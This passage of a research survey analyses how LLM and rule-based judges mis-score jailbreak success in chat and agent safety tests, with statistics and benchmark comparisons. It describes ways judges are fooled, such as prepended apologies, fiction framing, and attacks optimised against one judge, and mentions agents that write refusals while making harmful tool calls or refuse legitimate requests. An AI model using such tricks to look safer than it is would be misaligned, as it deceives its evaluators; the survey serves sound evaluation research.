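The term in brackets is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags successes and failures equally often. If J is between 0 and 1, the judge shrinks the difference but keeps the order. For example, suppose the true rates are 30% for A and 40% for B, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05:

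- A: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%
- B: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 41%

The true difference of 10 points is measured as 9 because J is 0.9. If J were negative, the judge would flag failures more often than successes, and the order would reverse.

If two judges each have a positive J and error rates that stay the same across systems, they should therefore rank the systems identically, apart from sampling error. If the ranking clearly changes under a new judge that applies the same definition, at least one judge's error rates probably differ between systems.

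### A reversed ranking

Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking even if the judge is better than chance on both systems. Keep the true rates at 30% and 40% and the false-positive rate at 0.05, but let the sensitivity be 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B:

- A: 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%
- B: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 23%

Model B can score as safer than model A even though B is easier to jailbreak. This could easily happen with agents if B often writes a refusal but makes the harmful tool call anyway, and the judge reads only the text. The judge would then miss many successful jailbreaks of B but few of A. If A is a model in chat and B is the same model with tools, these errors would hide the gap that the experiment was meant to measure.

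A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two systems and still report different attack success rates when the true rates are equal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, but reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system (its sensitivity is 0.76, against 0.90 on the second) and wrongly flags more failed attacks on the second (a rate of 0.30, against 0.16 on the first). Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

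Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found real data in which two LLM judges reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known correct answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But a Mistral Large judge put it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and a Gemma 4 31B judge put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and Gemma 4's was 0.18 and 0.53. These judges are unusually poor and the task is unrelated to jailbreaks, but the mechanism is the same.

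### Measuring agreement

Without a true rate, researchers can still measure how often two judges agree. Suppose that both score the same 200 transcripts:

| | Second judge: success | Second judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge: success** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **First judge: failure** | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 transcripts, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both usually record a failure. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both record a success in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases and a failure in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, for a total of 62%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges fill:

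`kappa = (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.61`

The success rate is 30% under the first judge and 20% under the second. This 10-point gap arises because the disagreements in the table split unevenly, 25 to 5. If they split 15 to 15, agreement would still be 85% and kappa would still be about 0.6, but the success rate would be 25% under both judges. Agreement and kappa therefore don't show whether the success rate holds when the judge changes.

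*ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research work, shows the same pattern in 9,874 pairs of verdicts. Its DeepSeek and Qwen judges agreed on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of about 0.72. But Qwen passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed, while DeepSeek passed 67 that Qwen failed, so the pass rate was 88% with Qwen and 82% with DeepSeek.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. Take two equally good judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, whose errors are independent. This is what happens when they score an easily jailbroken model and then a very resistant one:

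| True success rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 |

Kappa is lower on the resistant model even though the judges are no worse there. Two judges that nearly always record a failed attack would agree most of the time by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. A low kappa on a very safe model may therefore be weak evidence about the judges, and kappas from suites with different attack success rates are not comparable. Youden's J does not have this problem, which is why *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing judges, but it requires correct labels. When there are none, publishing all four counts lets readers calculate the agreement measure they need.

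### Whether agreement shows that a score is right

Papers often treat agreement between judges as evidence that a score is correct. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Both judges apply the right definition of success.
2. Both see the evidence they need.
3. They rarely make the same mistake on the same transcript.
4. They agree on most transcripts.
5. Therefore, most of their verdicts, and the resulting score, are right.

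An evaluator-shift comparison tests only whether the judges agree. Two judges can agree perfectly and both be wrong if they check for a written refusal when the question is whether the agent moved money. They can also apply the right definition and still misjudge the outcome because neither receives the tool calls.

The argument depends most on the judges making different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of transcripts, and about 1% of those shared verdicts are wrong. If they instead make exactly the same errors, they agree on every transcript, but 10% of the verdicts are wrong. Very high agreement therefore does not distinguish good judges from judges with the same blind spot.

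The judges' agreement in the table of 200 transcripts guarantees little about their accuracy. If both apply the same definition, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 30 disagreements, so their average accuracy can be at most 92.5%. It would be only 7.5% if every shared verdict were wrong, which is highly implausible but consistent with the table.

There is good evidence that judges share errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges of chat jailbreaks with human labels, and found some behaviours on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of the four judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on transcripts that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have been the same on those transcripts. The set included only transcripts that another judge had flagged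 as harmful, so it contained few easy refusals. The judges may share fewer errors on ordinary transcripts.

Choosing judges from different developers is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Fiedler's two judges came from Mistral and Google and still agreed on the wrong winner. Erez and colleagues compare mostly rule-based evaluators with a language model judge. They estimate the accuracy of both with a separate language model that never sees their verdicts, so it can't copy them, but it can still make the same mistakes. They also check this model against human labels, which is the more important safeguard.

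Agreement between evaluators is more persuasive when they work in different ways. A judge that reads the conversation and a rule that checks the bank's records are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Disagreement shows that at least one evaluator is wrong or that the evaluators use different definitions of success.

### Correcting a score with human labels

If people label a sample of the transcripts, researchers can estimate a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

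`corrected rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)`

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language model judges. The estimator works only if J is positive. In the reversal example, the corrected rate for B is (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05) = 40%, which is the true rate.

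The result depends on using the judge's error rates on B. If researchers measured the judge only on A and assumed it was equally good on B, they would get (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 21% for B, and the false gap between A and B would grow from 7.5 points to almost 9. A shared correction like this can never undo a reversal, because it divides the reported difference between the systems by a positive number, which doesn't change the sign. Fiedler saw this in the biology data, where a shared correction moved Gemma from 12.7 to 33 points behind with the Mistral judge.

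Separate corrections need many more labels. Suppose researchers have 1,000 transcripts per system, and people label 50 successes and 50 failures for each system. With the error rates in the reversal example, the corrected rates would be roughly 30% ± 7 points for A and 40% ± 16 points for B. The 10-point difference would be uncertain by about 17 points, so researchers could not tell which system was safer. Scoring more transcripts with the same judge would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of labels. Lee and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever type of transcript adds more uncertainty.

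An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human-labelled success rate for each system and refines it using the judge's scores on the remaining transcripts. When the judge is poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. When J is very low, a better judge or more human labels would probably help more than a more sophisticated correction.

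The result also depends on which transcripts people label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only those a judge flagged as harmful, which saves a lot of work because most attacks fail. It then multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that people consider harmful. This removes false positives but cannot recover missed successes. In the reversal example, it would lower A's rate to 27% and B's to 20%, so B would still look safer. Labelling only the transcripts on which two judges disagree similarly misses the errors they share. Nguyen and colleagues recommend labelling both the disagreements and a representative sample of all transcripts.

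### Attacks tuned against one judge

Many automated attacks use a judge to decide which attempts to keep or how to improve the next one. This tends to favor attempts the judge wrongly scores as successes along with real successes, so the attack may score lower under a different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes and an attack makes 50 attempts at each behaviour, independent errors alone would give the attack a success rate of 39.5%. Suppose the attack then submits one response per behaviour, choosing a flagged one where it can. A second judge with the same error rate, but whose errors are independent of the first judge's, would flag only about 1% of these responses. The rates differ even though the judges are equally accurate, because the attack had 50 chances to fool the first judge and one to fool the second.

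If an attack tuned against one judge scores lower under a second, the attack may have exploited the first judge, or the second judge may miss more real successes. A fair test would also re-score an attack that never used the first judge, on the same behaviours and model. If both attacks lost about the same share of their successes, the second judge would probably be stricter. A much larger loss for the tuned attack would suggest that it had exploited the first judge, although the difference could also arise because the two attacks produce different kinds of text.

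Re-scoring saved results with a second judge cannot fully remove the first judge's influence. If an attack stops as soon as the first judge labels an attempt a success, it never makes later attempts, one of which might have been a real success. The second judge's rate is then the share of saved results it labels successful. Measuring how well the attack would have done with the second judge guiding it would require running the attack again.

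## How judges of chat jailbreaks disagree

Most research on jailbreak judges uses chat responses, where the judge reads only a request and one answer. Even so, the same responses can get an attack success rate near zero or above 90%, depending on the evaluator. The better judges match human labels about 90% of the time on mixed sets of responses, but do much worse on responses that another judge misclassified.

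### From refusal phrases to language models

Early attack papers often counted an attack as a success if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". Like a forbidden-action rule, this test checks form and not meaning. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a request for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children, but the rule recorded a jailbreak because the warning contained no refusal phrase.

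Later papers used judges, but the judges differed. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the criteria in seven attack papers. Some were based on whether the response answered the question, some on how harmful it was, and others on whether it complied with Meta's or OpenAI's safety policy. JailbreakEval, a 2024 toolkit, compared 20 evaluators. Erez and colleagues cite it among the earlier evidence that success rates depend on the evaluator.

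Three experts labelled 200 responses for *JailbreakBench* (2024), a chat suite, and agreed with each other about 95% of the time. A rule that searches for refusal phrases matched their labels on 56.0% of responses. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, matched 72.0%, and the classifier released with HarmBench matched 78.3%. *JailbreakBench* adopted Llama 3 70B as its judge because it performed about as well as GPT-4 and its open weights make results easier to reproduce.

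Rules are still common in automated scanners, which run large collections of attacks against a model. In Garak, the open-source scanner that Erez and colleagues studied, 82% of the built-in evaluators are rules. They used Grok 4.1 to re-score responses that Garak had scored, and the two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories and on more than half in six. With GPT-5.2's verdicts taken as correct, Grok was right on 89% of responses in the 22 categories and Garak's evaluators on 72%, although Garak's were more accurate in four of those categories. Replacing only the few evaluators with the most room for improvement raised accuracy to 81.9% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan.

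The reference model also makes mistakes. It matched one researcher's labels on 93% of 200 responses, and in 10 of the 14 disagreements it counted a failed attack as a success. Some of Garak's categories also test for other problems, such as invented software packages, so the results cover more than jailbreaks.

### From precision and recall to a success rate

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are actual successes.

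Multiplying the reported rate by precision gives the share of all responses that the judge flags correctly. Multiplying the true rate by recall gives the same share, so:

`reported rate = true rate × recall / precision`

Gao does not give the reported rates, but the number of correct flags for each judge implies that about 270 of the 596 responses were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column follows from that:

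| Judge | Precision | Recall | Recall / precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 3% |

The judges' reported rates differ by up to 50 percentage points on identical responses. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision, so it would look like the best judge in a paper that reported only precision, but it misses more than four-fifths of the successful jailbreaks.

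These ratios do not carry over to a model that is harder to jailbreak, because precision falls when fewer attacks succeed. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in this set. If it did the same on a model with a true success rate of 5%, it would report a rate of about 20%.

The results do not show that trained classifiers are better judges than language models in general. The three language models are small and fairly old, and Gao used one prompt without tuning it, which may explain part of their low recall. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers built this set to validate it.

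### Eight evaluators on the same 330 responses

Huang and colleagues compared a wider range of evaluators on JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak attempts. They removed responses with refusal phrases, so the remaining cases are harder than average. Human labelers counted a response as a success only if it gave a complete, clear and relevant answer, which 73 responses (22%) did.

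The table shows seven of the eight evaluators, each named after the attack paper, benchmark or classifier it comes from. The reported rates are again calculated from the published figures.

| Evaluator | What it looks for | Recall | Precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | Any relevant help, or willingness to give it | 99% | 24% | 92% |
| PastTense | Harmful and compliant content | 75% | 40% | 42% |
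| HarmBench classifier | The specified harmful behaviour | 85% | 53% | 35% |
| CodeAttack | A breach of OpenAI's policy | 73% | 46% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 26% | 69% | 8% |
| DAN | A direct reply to the request | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Llama Guard | A breach of Meta's policy | 0% | None flagged | 0% |

Different definitions of a successful jailbreak explain much of the range. JailbreakRadar counts partial help, and even a stated willingness to help, as success, and most responses without a refusal offer at least one of these. Many of its "false positives" are therefore correct by its own definition. Definitions explain Llama Guard's results less convincingly. It covers only certain kinds of harm, but it missed all 73 successes, which suggests a problem with how it was set up.

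*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used the same 330 responses, along with JailbreakQR, a set of 400 that includes refusals. Five of its six evaluators ran on the same judge model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified to refuse less, so the differences between those five come from their methods. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, cannot run on another model.

JADES was the most accurate evaluator on both sets, at 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and checks how well the response answers each one. StrongREJECT came second on both, at 89.5% and 93.0%. It first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. The single yes-or-no prompt from *JailbreakBench* was less accurate, which suggests that breaking the judgement into parts helps.

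StrongREJECT's results also appear to depend heavily on the judge model. Its reported success rate on JailMeter-Eva was 8% when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini, but the figures from the later test imply 24% with Qwen3.8. The change of model is probably the main reason, although the cut-offs may also have differed. A paper that names the scoring method but not the judge model therefore omits a detail that can change the result substantially.

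With Qwen3.8 as the judge model, reported rates on this set were much closer together. The published accuracy figures imply rates of 23% for JADES, 26% for the yes-or-no prompt and 22% for the human labels. The yes-or-no prompt misjudged 48 responses, but its 30 false positives and 18 false negatives largely cancelled out. They might not cancel out for a single attack that tends to produce one kind of error.

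### Responses that have already fooled a judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much bleaker conclusion, based on 6,642 human-labelled responses. Four open models produced these responses to harmful requests covering 100 HarmBench behaviours. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid other people to label the rest.

The researchers name the three changes in the judged text that the previous section described. "Attack shift" can make a model's output garbled or strange, "model shift" is a change in writing style, and "data shift" is a change in the type of harm, such as from explicit violence to subtler propaganda.

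The accuracy test used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four judges averaged 57% according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption. The effect of changing the attack also depended on the model. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. A different cut-off would not have helped much. Scores from JailJudge, one of the four judges, separated Llama's harmful responses from its harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

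These cases are unusually hard because a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every labelled response as harmful. The paper counts 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. It swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common, so the counts are probably right. If so, nearly four-fifths of the StrongREJECT judge's flags were false positives.

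A judge can do badly on flagged responses and still have high overall accuracy. Suppose one judge flags 10% of all responses, and another classifies 57% of those and 99% of the rest correctly. The second judge's overall accuracy is then about 95%. But the attack success rate comes from the flagged responses, so high overall accuracy on a set full of easy refusals is weak evidence that the rate is right.

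False alarms that build up over many attempts can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which can try each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour. If 20% of flagged responses are really harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful. But if the judge consistently misclassifies responses about a particular behaviour, all ten could be false alarms.

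The researchers also released ReliableBench, a subset of 41 behaviours on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. They chose the behaviours using the same judges' accuracy on the same responses, so accuracy on new responses will probably be lower than 70%, which already leaves a lot of error. Leaving out harms that are difficult to judge also makes the suite less representative, and an attack or model could appear safe on it but be dangerous in other areas.

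### Incomplete and vague answers

Davis and colleagues measured errors separately for different types of response, using human labels from the chat suite SORRY-Bench. They asked three small language models whether each response complied with the request, and compared them with a rule that looks for a refusal phrase at the start. The table shows how often each was wrong:

| Type of response | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Refusal-phrase rule |
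|---|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal | 3% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 3% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Incoherent text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Incomplete answer | 79% | 67% | 27% | 0% |
| Substantive answer | 74% | 82% | 30% | 12% |

The percentages are consistent with about 34 responses of each type, so small differences mean little. But the large differences show that no single correction would work for all three models. The measured success rate on a set of only general refusals would be 38% with Gemma as the judge and 0% with Ministral, while on a set of only substantive answers it would be 70% and 18%. The judges' high error rates on substantive answers also mean that vagueness cannot be the only problem.

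The same researchers report that the success rate of one attack, I-GCG, ranged from 6% with Qwen as the judge to 88% with Gemma. They ran the attack again for each judge and used that judge to guide it, so the 82-point range does not isolate the effect of scoring with a different judge, although they present it as the result of changing only the judge.

One judging method gives a model only the response and asks it to infer the request. The model then compares this reconstructed request with the original and with similar decoys. This almost eliminated false positives on refusals, but it missed many real successes, because an answer can be harmful without revealing exactly what the user asked for.

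### Apologies, stories and other surface features

A judge's verdict can also change when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 chat responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. Human labels for the versions written as stories matched the original labels exactly.

The HarmBench classifier's false-negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, rose from 0.12 to 0.36 on the stories, which is 12 more misses among 50 harmful responses. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses, so its reported success rate would have fallen from 55% to 39%. Llama Guard 3's would have risen from 54% to 58%. An attack that asks for fiction could therefore look weaker or stronger than a plain request depending on the judge, even if the responses were equally harmful.

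Apologies have a similar effect. Gao added an apologetic refusal to the start of harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged, and left the harmful text unchanged. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on 0.4% of them, Phi-3.5-mini on 39% and Qwen2.5-7B on 83%. The apology seems to have affected how Phi and Qwen judged the rest of the response.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic answer as safer, Command R often chose the one without the apology, and Command R Plus nearly always recognised the tie. A more realistic test compared answers from different models, with apologies added to one model's answers. The apologies changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points.

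The judges compared answers to decide which was safer, so the figures do not translate directly into attack success rates. They do show how a model could be rated safer than it is by apologising more often. Larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones did, but were not consistently less sensitive to apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

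### The same classifier on unfamiliar responses

The HarmBench classifier appears in many of these studies, which makes it possible to compare its accuracy on different responses:

| Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 596 from HarmBench's own validation set | 90% |
| 400 from JailbreakQR, including refusals | 88% |
| 100 in their original style, before rewriting as stories | 83% |
| 330 from JailMeter-Eva, without refusals | 80% |
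| 200 labelled by three experts | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests, already flagged by another judge | 45% |

The classifier did best on the set built to validate it. Unfamiliar text is probably part of the reason it did worse on the other sets, but those sets also contain different shares of difficult cases and define success differently, so the table cannot show how much each factor contributes. Whatever the cause, a researcher who uses the classifier on a new model or attack should label some of the new responses instead of relying on the 90% figure.

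### How far human labels are a standard

Every accuracy figure above treats human labels as correct, or relies on a model that people checked. Random mistakes matter little when several people label each response. If pairs of experts agree 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, each expert is wrong about 2.6% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 0.2% of the time.

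Human labellers can also share mistakes. Two people labelled 80 of Gao's altered responses, all of which still contained the harmful content, and agreed on 75. In two of the five disagreements, the added refusal had misled one labeller. A majority vote would not correct this mistake if most labellers read only the opening sentence.

Small differences between good judges are also uncertain. On JailbreakQR, JADES was right about 11 more of the 400 responses than StrongREJECT. The JADES team created this dataset, and their idea of a successful jailbreak may have influenced both the labels and JADES itself. JADES also won on JailMeter-Eva, which a competing team created, so its lead is unlikely to come only from being tested on its own team's data.

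A bigger limitation is that labellers in different studies use different definitions. Suppose a model gives half the steps for a harmful task, along with several warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tells labellers to count partial help like this as harmful, and to count broken code as harmful too if the model was trying to comply. On JailMeter-Eva, the same half-finished answer counts as a failed jailbreak because it is incomplete. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* counts partial successes on JailbreakQR as successes, then scores the same evaluators on JailMeter-Eva, where partial successes count as failures.

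A judge that applied one of these definitions perfectly would therefore lose accuracy on a set that uses another. Judges may also disagree with people in some cases because they lack instructions that the people had. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges agreed with people only 62% to 71% of the time on which answer was safer, but the people had received training and a detailed safety guide that the judges did not have. Researchers can use human labels to check how well a judge applies a stated definition, but they still have to decide whether that definition fits the harm they want to measure.

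## Whether agents' safety scores survive a change of judge

Some agents' safety scores barely move when the judge changes, but in one study most of an apparent improvement disappeared. The best evidence comes from researchers who rescored all of an agent's saved transcripts with a second judge. Others had a second judge check only a sample, which shows how often the two judges agree but only roughly how the published score would change.

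### A refusal rate that barely moved

*Membrane* tests guards, which screen each request before it reaches an agent. It compares five guards and an unguarded agent built on Qwen3-8B, using 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks from AgentHarm. The harmful tasks are tested in their original wording and as rewritten by six jailbreak methods. An attack counts as a success if neither the guard nor the agent refuses, so the success rate doesn't measure how much of the task the agent completed.

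The original judge was Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5-Mini then judged the same responses, repeating all 14,584 of Gemini's stored calls across AgentHarm and the chat suite HarmBench. On AgentHarm, the two judges agreed on at least 99.65% of calls for every system, and no attack success rate changed by more than 0.2 points. The F1 score, which combines refusing harmful tasks with accepting benign ones, changed by at most 0.3 points, and the ranking of the six systems stayed the same.

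This is the strongest published evidence that safety scores from an agent test hold under a new judge, but the check was fairly easy to pass. When a guard blocks a request, the run ends and no judge reads it, so a new judge cannot change the result. The original scorer also stopped reading a run at the first message that Gemini labeled a refusal. GPT-5-Mini never received the later messages, so it could not overturn those verdicts, though the researchers say this affects only four samples.

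A bigger problem is that the judges had little to disagree about, because the unguarded agent failed to refuse 98.5% of harmful tasks on average across the six jailbreak methods. Two judges that each recorded "no refusal" that often would agree about 97% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated.

The same change of judge had a much larger effect in chat. On HarmBench, the unguarded model's attack success rate rose by 10.4 points because GPT-5-Mini counted more of the model's encoded outputs as compliance. Any harmful prompt that a guard let through counted as a successful attack, so the guards' HarmBench scores did not involve a judge. The new judge would therefore make the guards look about 10 points better relative to no guard.

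The unchanged ranking on AgentHarm is also less informative than it sounds, because most of the systems were too far apart for small changes to reorder them. Two guards, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, had average F1 scores within about 0.2 points across the six attacks, but both scores fell by 0.1 in the replay, so their order stayed the same. With 176 tasks, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about 7 points either way, so neither judge's scores can show which guard is better.

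A more demanding test would use agents that refuse some attacks and comply with others. *Membrane* has suitable runs, in which unguarded agents built on GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse between 31% and 74% of harmful tasks, depending on the attack. The replay did not include these runs, and scoring them would require different judges, because the two models would otherwise be grading their own agents.

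### An improvement under only one judge

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, test agents that represent one person in a conversation with another. In one task, an agent sells a used car and must not reveal the lowest price the seller would accept. The agent can also fail by refusing the seller's legitimate requests. The pressure comes from the other party rather than the user, so these are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, but judging the runs raises similar problems.

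Li and Shi trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate a larger one that had instructions to stay loyal. They ran the small model before and after this training on 36 tasks with three system messages each, and repeated everything five times. Two judges then scored the same 1,080 runs. The table shows the average number of failures per 108 runs, along with a separate check for leaked facts:

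| Evaluator | Before training | After training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 47.8 | 39.2 | 0.011 |
| Claude Haiku | 42.6 | 41.4 | 0.75 |
| Leak check | 15.8 | 13.8 | 0.53 |

Training seems to have prevented about 9 failures per 108 runs with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but only about 1 with Haiku, which could easily be chance. Failures fell under both judges, but a developer deciding whether the training is worthwhile would reach opposite conclusions depending on the judge.

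One result can be significant and the other not significant even when the difference between them is small, so the two p-values alone don't prove that the judges disagree about the size of the improvement. A direct test would compare the two estimated reductions, 8.6 and 1.2, on the same runs, but Li and Shi don't report one.

Cohen's kappa between the judges was 0.42 before training and 0.08 after it, which suggests that their disagreement is real. If those values cover the runs in the table, the judges agreed on about 72% of runs before training and 57% after. They would have disagreed on about 46 of every 108 runs from the trained model, even though their totals differ by only 2.2. The training seems to have changed the judges' error rates as well as the model's behaviour, which would explain why the improvement depends on the judge.

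Haiku counted more failures than GPT-5-mini on the trained model (41.4 against 39.2). Li and Shi describe Haiku as systematically more lenient on that model, but in their totals it was more lenient only before training.

The definition of harm leaves judges a lot of room to disagree, because a run counts as harmful if the judge raises any of five flags: fabrication, deception, acting against the person represented, revealing a private limit, or failing to follow a legitimate instruction. A judge that wrongly raised each flag in 3% of harmless runs, independently of the others, would call about 14% of harmless runs harmful.

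Most of the failures also involve the flag that is probably hardest to judge, failing to follow a legitimate instruction. This flag applied to 32 of the 33 harmful runs in one set of 108 runs after training. If an agent declines to answer a question about the car, the judge must decide whether the agent was protecting the seller or being needlessly unhelpful.

The leak check can't show which judge is right, because it covers only one kind of failure. It searches the transcript for known ways of stating each secret and uses a language model to catch paraphrases. Li and Shi call it independent of the judges, but the language model means it isn't purely mechanical.

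Li and Shi's main finding, which concerns 13 larger models, is probably less sensitive to a change of judge. Nine of the models failed in at most 19.5% of runs and three in at least 53.6%, mostly by refusing too much. Li and Shi support this result by reporting that three judges agreed perfectly on 60 runs, but they chose runs with a clear verdict, so the agreement is weak evidence about the rest. The size of the gap is better evidence. The two judges differed by about 5 percentage points on the small model before training, and a change of that size would not close a gap of 34 points. It could easily reorder the nine better models, though, since their failure rates range from 5.5% to 19.5%.

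### Partial help and the harm threshold

*Before Retrieval Begins* uses the record to determine whether an agent fetched a web page for a harmful request, so it needs a judge only to rate the harmfulness of the answer. GPT-4o gives that rating out of 5, and 3 or more counts as harmful.

Two other judges rated a sample of 400 answers with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of the 369 answers it scored (kappa 0.77), and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 89.8% of all 400 (kappa 0.70). The overall harm rate was nearly the same with GPT-4o (78%) and Gemini (79%).

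GPT-4o agreed with Claude much less on answers from two of the seven models. The table's first two columns of figures compare the two judges on about 50 answers per model. The last two show how often GPT-4o rated an answer harmful after a tool call in the main experiment, under the original threshold and a stricter one.

| Model | Agreement | Kappa | Harmful at 3 or more | Harmful at 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
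| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 0.63 | 51% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 0.52 | 60% | 24% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 93% | 0.83 | 69% | 59% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 0.82 | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 0.87 | 78% | 69% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98% | 0.93 | 87% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The two Llama models are also the most affected by the threshold. About a third of their answers after a tool call scored exactly 3, compared with a tenth or less for the other models. The instructions use 3 for answers that engage with the request without being glaringly inappropriate, so two judges can easily put such an answer on different sides of the threshold.

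The stricter threshold lowers the average harm rate from 74.5% to 59.5%. The seven models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change a lot. For example, Granite's lead over Llama-3.2-3B grows from 18 points to 41.

The researchers attribute the judges' disagreement on the Llama models to noise near the threshold, because the two judges' overall harm rates for each model differ by at most 8 points. That is reasonable for the seven-model average. But the two Llama models are only 9 points apart at the original threshold, so a shift of up to 8 points in either rate could nearly erase the difference.

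A graduate student who scored the same sample agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of answers, less often than either of the other judges did. The judges may apply the instructions in a similar way that differs from the student's. The published kappa of 0.738 for this comparison overstates the agreement. GPT-4o marked 78% of the sample as harmful, so 86% agreement on yes-or-no verdicts corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.67. The researchers may have calculated the higher figure from the five-point scores.

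Another test checked whether GPT-4o is lenient towards a model from its own developer. Claude re-scored all 125 answers that GPT-4.1 gave after a tool call on a harmful request, and the two judges agreed on 98.4% of them. The harm rate was 43.2% with GPT-4o and 44.8% with Claude, so there is little sign of leniency. This is stronger evidence than the AgentHarm result that scores hold when the judge changes, because harmful and harmless answers were both common.

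### Judges that score only the chat side

In the two studies that score chat replies with a judge and tool calls with fixed rules, a new judge would change only the chat scores in the comparison.

The chat judge of Rodríguez and colleagues, Qwen3Guard, belongs to the same family as two of their eight models, so they had Llama-3.1-8B re-score 40 chat replies from each model. They report Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure that is less distorted than Cohen's kappa when nearly all verdicts are the same:

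`AC1 = (agreement − e) / (1 − e), where e = 2q(1 − q)`

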